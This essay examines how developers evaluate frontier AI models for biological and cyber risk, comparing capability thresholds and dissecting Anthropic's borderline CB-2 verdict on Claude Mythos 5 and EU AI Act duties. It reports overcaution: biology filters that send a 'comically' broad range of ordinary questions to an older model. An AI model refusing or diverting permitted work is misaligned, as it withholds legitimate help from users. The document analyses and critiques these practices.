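Evaluators should interpret the same test result differently in biology and cybersecurity because biological work has physical bottlenecks. Even if a model writes a perfect laboratory protocol, someone still has to carry it out, whereas one person can run many copies of an agent that can complete a whole cyberattack at once. High capability scores therefore translate into harm more directly in cybersecurity, although a single biological event could be far more severe.

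Some cyber abilities are as hard to measure as biological ones. Tricking people into giving away a password depends on how they respond, and NIST considers automated tests of this less mature. Uplift, meaning how much a model helps a human attacker, also needs separate evidence. UK AISI did not measure it for the Astra models, so Zero Energy leaves open how much they would help an attacker who uses them as assistants.

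In cybersecurity, evaluators also have a harder time telling misuse from legitimate work. A developer may ask a model to find a program's vulnerabilities in order to fix them, and an attacker may make the same request in order to exploit them. NIST suggests giving verified defenders access to a capable model first, so that they can fix some flaws before attackers find them. This helps only to the extent that defenders act in time. Organisations are often slow to install security updates, and some old systems can no longer receive them.

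Parts of biology evaluation already resemble the cybersecurity column. For example, a program scores the computer tasks in *ABC-Bench*. For such tasks, biology evaluators can use methods from cybersecurity, including repeated runs, cost records and contained copies of online services. They can't use these methods to find out whether a design works in a living organism.

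## From test results to a release decision

A developer deciding whether to release a model may have benchmark scores, uplift studies, expert opinions and safeguard tests that disagree with one another. Leading developers compare this evidence with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which they commit to stronger safeguards. No single test measures whether a model has reached a threshold, such as being able to help a beginner make a known weapon, so someone has to judge whether the evidence as a whole fits the threshold's description.

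### Combining the evidence

Several worrying results are stronger evidence than one if the tests have different weaknesses. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has crossed a threshold, and a worrying test result is three times as likely from a model that has crossed it as from one that hasn't. One such result raises the estimate to 25%, and a second, independent result of the same strength raises it to 50%. But if both tests graded plans that nobody carried out, they share a weakness and the second result may add little evidence, in which case the estimate should stay close to 25%.

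The developer also needs a default for inconclusive evidence. NIST's advice to err on the side of caution implies treating the threshold as crossed. The opposite default would let a developer release a model with weaker safeguards just because its tests were too poor to settle the question.

Someone also has to be responsible for the decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assigns it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. They approve each Risk Report, a review of the dangers of the company's models that appears every three to six months. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only if it rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the danger.

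### What each developer counts as crossing

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In footnotes to CB-2, it describes a well-resourced team as one with, for example, millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading universities. To meet CB-2, the weapon would have to be able to cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19, and the model would have to replace a specialist whose expertise perhaps hundreds of people in the world have.

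The table compares these thresholds with those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain a known weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage, and use it |
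| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Design and use a new weapon, from start to finish |
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model operates the equipment itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without people |
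| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |

CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold describe nearly the same situation. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and for CB-2 Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed dates keep the baseline from rising with each release. Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to test because expected harm depends on how many people try to cause harm and how much damage they do, as well as on what the model can do.

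The companies have reached different conclusions about their models. *BioTIER* reports that OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its threshold, though Gemini 3 Pro reached a lower "alert threshold". Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro had outperformed every expert who took the Virology Capabilities Test. The labels alone are not enough to tell whether the models differ in ability or the companies set different thresholds.

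### A threshold revised two weeks before the verdict

Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 on 26 May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern", according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires the model to substitute for world-leading specialists.

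In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the AI blogger thezvi objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and therefore weakens the policy. A model can now help a weapons team in many other ways without crossing it, so the threshold makes sense only if a shortage of top specialists is the only obstacle that matters. He also points out that Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model and its tests.

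The new wording is defensible. "Significant help" could describe a good literature search, so a threshold based on it might catch models that add little danger. But the change came just before Anthropic had to apply the threshold to its most capable model, and probably affected the result.

### The verdict on Claude Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic introduced one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has extra filters for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports these tests:

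| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming in biology | Specialists, including a panel from the consultancy Deloitte, probed the model | Two biologists rated it as comparable to or better than a knowledgeable specialist |
| Chemistry planning trial | 7 PhD chemists with the model, 3 with the internet only | Moderate uplift overall |
| Biology planning trial | 5 teams of 3 people | Moderate to high uplift at most steps, but critical gaps in every plan |
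| Crop disease exercise | 6 PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary disease | Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| Long virology tasks | Two multi-step tasks for an AI agent, with a cut-off of 0.80 | 0.77 and 0.91 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.56 |
| DNA supplier checks | Ten design targets, with concern beginning at ten successes on at least one method | 2 of 10 |
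| RNA design and prediction | Comparison with 57 skilled people | Above the 75th percentile on both parts |
| Predicting whether a virus shell will form | 1,000 unpublished variants of a harmless virus used in gene therapy | Better than a standard protein model |

Anthropic treated the model as CB-1. It had already been unable to rule out CB-1 for earlier models, so it would have needed compelling evidence to decide otherwise for this one. The model scored 0.77, just below the cut-off and below an earlier model's 0.81, but this did not change the decision. Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers that skipped small steps the rubric rewarded. This is a sensible use of a cut-off, since a near miss on one task is weak evidence about whether a model has reached the threshold.

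Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It expected the model to speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success, and thought it might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. Those findings would probably have been enough to cross the threshold under its old wording.

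The crop disease exercise was the strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic took the generalists' success to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. However, all six teams used the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would have won without it. The exercise was also small, and generalist teams would take the top two places 20% of the time if luck alone decided the ranking.

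Anthropic gave two main reasons for deciding that the model had not crossed the threshold. First, the model extended and recombined published work but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered new, which is directly relevant because the threshold concerns new weapons. Second, its strategic judgement was poor. It carried out plans despite having detected their flaws, and it overlooked how errors build up over a long project.

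Some other weaknesses described in the card matter less. Reviewers found arithmetic mistakes and invented citations, but the team in Anthropic's definition includes people with PhDs, who could catch many of these. Anthropic also expects better prompts and software to reduce the invented citations and data.

Anthropic also lists as a limitation that it could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory. The designs might work, so the lack of testing isn't evidence that the model falls short. The company counted uncertainty towards crossing the CB-1 threshold but not the CB-2 threshold.

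### How much depended on the label

Anthropic took many of the precautions that crossing the CB-2 threshold would have called for. Its CB-2 policy is to apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider range of uses. Fable 5 has new filters for advanced biological research. When a user triggers one in Anthropic's own apps, an older Claude Opus model answers instead. Vetted researchers can apply for access to the biological abilities of Mythos 5.

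The label mattered more for security. At CB-2, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. This would probably require about the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Yet Anthropic admits in the June card that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities. If the company had declared the threshold crossed, it would have had trouble showing that it met its own recommendation, although its policy doesn't commit it to doing so unilaterally.

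The verdict also affects later models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 again reported a model at CB-1 but not CB-2, and described it as no more capable overall than Fable 5. Such a comparison saves work, but it is only as reliable as the borderline judgement about the earlier model. A model that is no more capable overall may also still be better at biology.

### Why a step score is not a risk estimate

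Even an undisputed test result falls well short of an estimate of risk. Suppose a harmful project has five independent steps. Someone without a model has a 50% chance of success at each of four steps and a 20% chance at the fifth. A model raises the fifth to 80%:

without the model: 0.5⁴ × 0.2 = 1.25%

with the model: 0.5⁴ × 0.8 = 5%.

A developer could give different impressions of the same model by truthfully reporting that it raised success at one step by 60 percentage points, that it quadrupled the chance of completing the project, or that it raised that chance by 3.75 percentage points.

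The calculation also depends on the steps being independent. Suppose half of all actors have the skills for all four of the other steps, and the rest have the skills for none of them. The success rate at each of these steps is still 50%, but half the actors now get through all four, so the overall rate becomes 10% without the model and 40% with it, eight times the earlier figures. Tests of single steps can't distinguish these cases, which is one reason to follow the same people through a whole project.

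To turn the 5% into a risk, evaluators need to know:

- how many people try, how often, and whether the model encourages more of them to try;
- whether they can get materials and equipment and avoid being caught;
- how much harm a success would cause;
- what the same people could do with other tools.

If ten people tried in a decade, the model would raise the expected number of successes from 0.125 to 0.5. If it also led ten more people to try, the number would be 1. If suppliers' checks then stopped nine in ten of these projects, the number would fall to 0.1, slightly below the original 0.125, although the step score is the same in all three cases.

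Evidence about attempts is starting to appear. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). This suggests that developers should take trained users seriously in their threat profiles. The announcement can't be used to estimate how common such attempts are, because a company sees only what happens on its own service and may miss some of that. It also doesn't prove that any of the scientists wanted a weapon.

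### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the category for the most advanced models, to assess biological risk. Systemic risks include lowering the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons (ASIS International, *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers*). The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to comply, and its safety and security chapter sets out what the European Commission (2025) calls "concrete state-of-the-art practices".

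Companies that sign the Code agree to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, evaluate the model, and release it only if the remaining risk is acceptable. They also report their assessment to the EU's AI Office. The Code does not prescribe a particular biology test or a pass mark.

This leaves providers considerable freedom, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds that the results are hard to compare. Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. If beginners complete a task 5% of the time with the internet alone, 15% with last year's model and 18% with a new one, one provider could report an uplift of 13 percentage points over the internet alone, and another could use the same results to report an uplift of 3 points over last year's model.

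GovAI makes nine recommendations, with these priorities:

- evaluate the risks of trusted access, where selected users get a less restricted model;
- set up processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reports after release;
- report how well safeguards perform and how well they withstand misuse;
- match each capability threshold to a named response;
- report biological uplift in a standard format.

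The first applies directly to Mythos 5, whose safety depends on who gets access and what they do with it, which tests of the public version can't measure. A standard reporting format would probably help soonest, since developers could report success rates with and without the model from trials they already run. Comparing safeguards will take longer. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026) found no agreed way to judge whether they work.

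Specialised biological models may escape the duty altogether. Tech Policy Press argues that the Commission's guidelines leave them largely outside the rules, despite the Act's clear concern with biological risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act's wording as ambiguous and concludes that requiring providers of such models to assess and reduce dual-use risks would be desirable.

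### What outsiders can check

A reader of the June card can compare the automated scores with the cut-offs, see how few people took part in each trial, and judge whether the argument fits the wording of the threshold. Readers can also compare the virology score with SecureBio's results for other companies' models. But they can't examine the teams' plans or the individual marks, so they can't tell whether another panel would have agreed. Anthropic has good reason not to publish plans for weapons, though it could let a trusted reviewer read them.

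Anthropic's policy requires external review of a Risk Report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research. A borderline judgment about biological risk does not trigger a review, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

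Outside organisations contributed to the tests. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished sequences that the model could not have memorised, and Deloitte's specialists gave a second opinion on its abilities. However, the public has only Anthropic's summary of their work, and outside testers may also share blind spots. SecureBio helped develop all three automated tests for known weapons in the June card. The EU's AI Office has had a contract since February 2026 with a consortium that includes SecureBio and GovAI, and SecureBio had already won a contract from the US centre then called CAISI (SecureBio (2026)). If governments and developers use similar tests, agreement between their results is weaker evidence than it would be if the tests were independent.

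Governments can contribute threat information and classified testing, which CAISI's agreements with developers allow. They publish much less about biology than about cybersecurity. The June card includes results from UK AISI on the model's cyber abilities, but its biology section names no government tester. Outsiders therefore can't use a government's findings to check Anthropic's verdict on CB-2.

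Testing the model would also miss failures in how a company uses it. In August, Anthropic disclosed in a Risk Report that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). An evaluator who tested only the public version would have found the filters working, and would have needed access to the company's internal systems to find the failure.

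Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed giving outsiders that kind of access. Under his plan, government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's, and regulators could block a release (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*), so the developer would no longer make the final decision alone.

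### Too weak to reassure, or too quick to alarm

Some critics think the tests are too weak to be reassuring. gentic.news argues that when a threshold is hard to measure, evaluators are more likely to conclude that a model hasn't crossed it. CB-2 is a clear example because nobody can run the project it describes, and the resulting lack of proof counts in the model's favour.

Other critics think the tests exaggerate the danger, and both *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues give them some support. Anthropic partly agrees, and gave less weight to impressive results from short tests because AI often does worse in real work and because getting the best results from a model still takes considerable expertise.

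Caution also hinders legitimate users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complains that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biological questions sends users to the older model. Anthropic acknowledges that it prioritized its filters' coverage over their precision so it could launch Fable 5 sooner.

Both criticisms apply to Mythos 5. The tests were too limited either to show that the model could replace a world-leading specialist or to rule it out. A yes-or-no threshold is poorly suited to such a result. gentic.news proposes intermediate warning levels, and Google DeepMind's alert threshold already works in a similar way. With a level between CB-1 and CB-2, Anthropic could have tied the new filters and stronger security to the finding it was most confident in, that the model can significantly help a well-resourced team.
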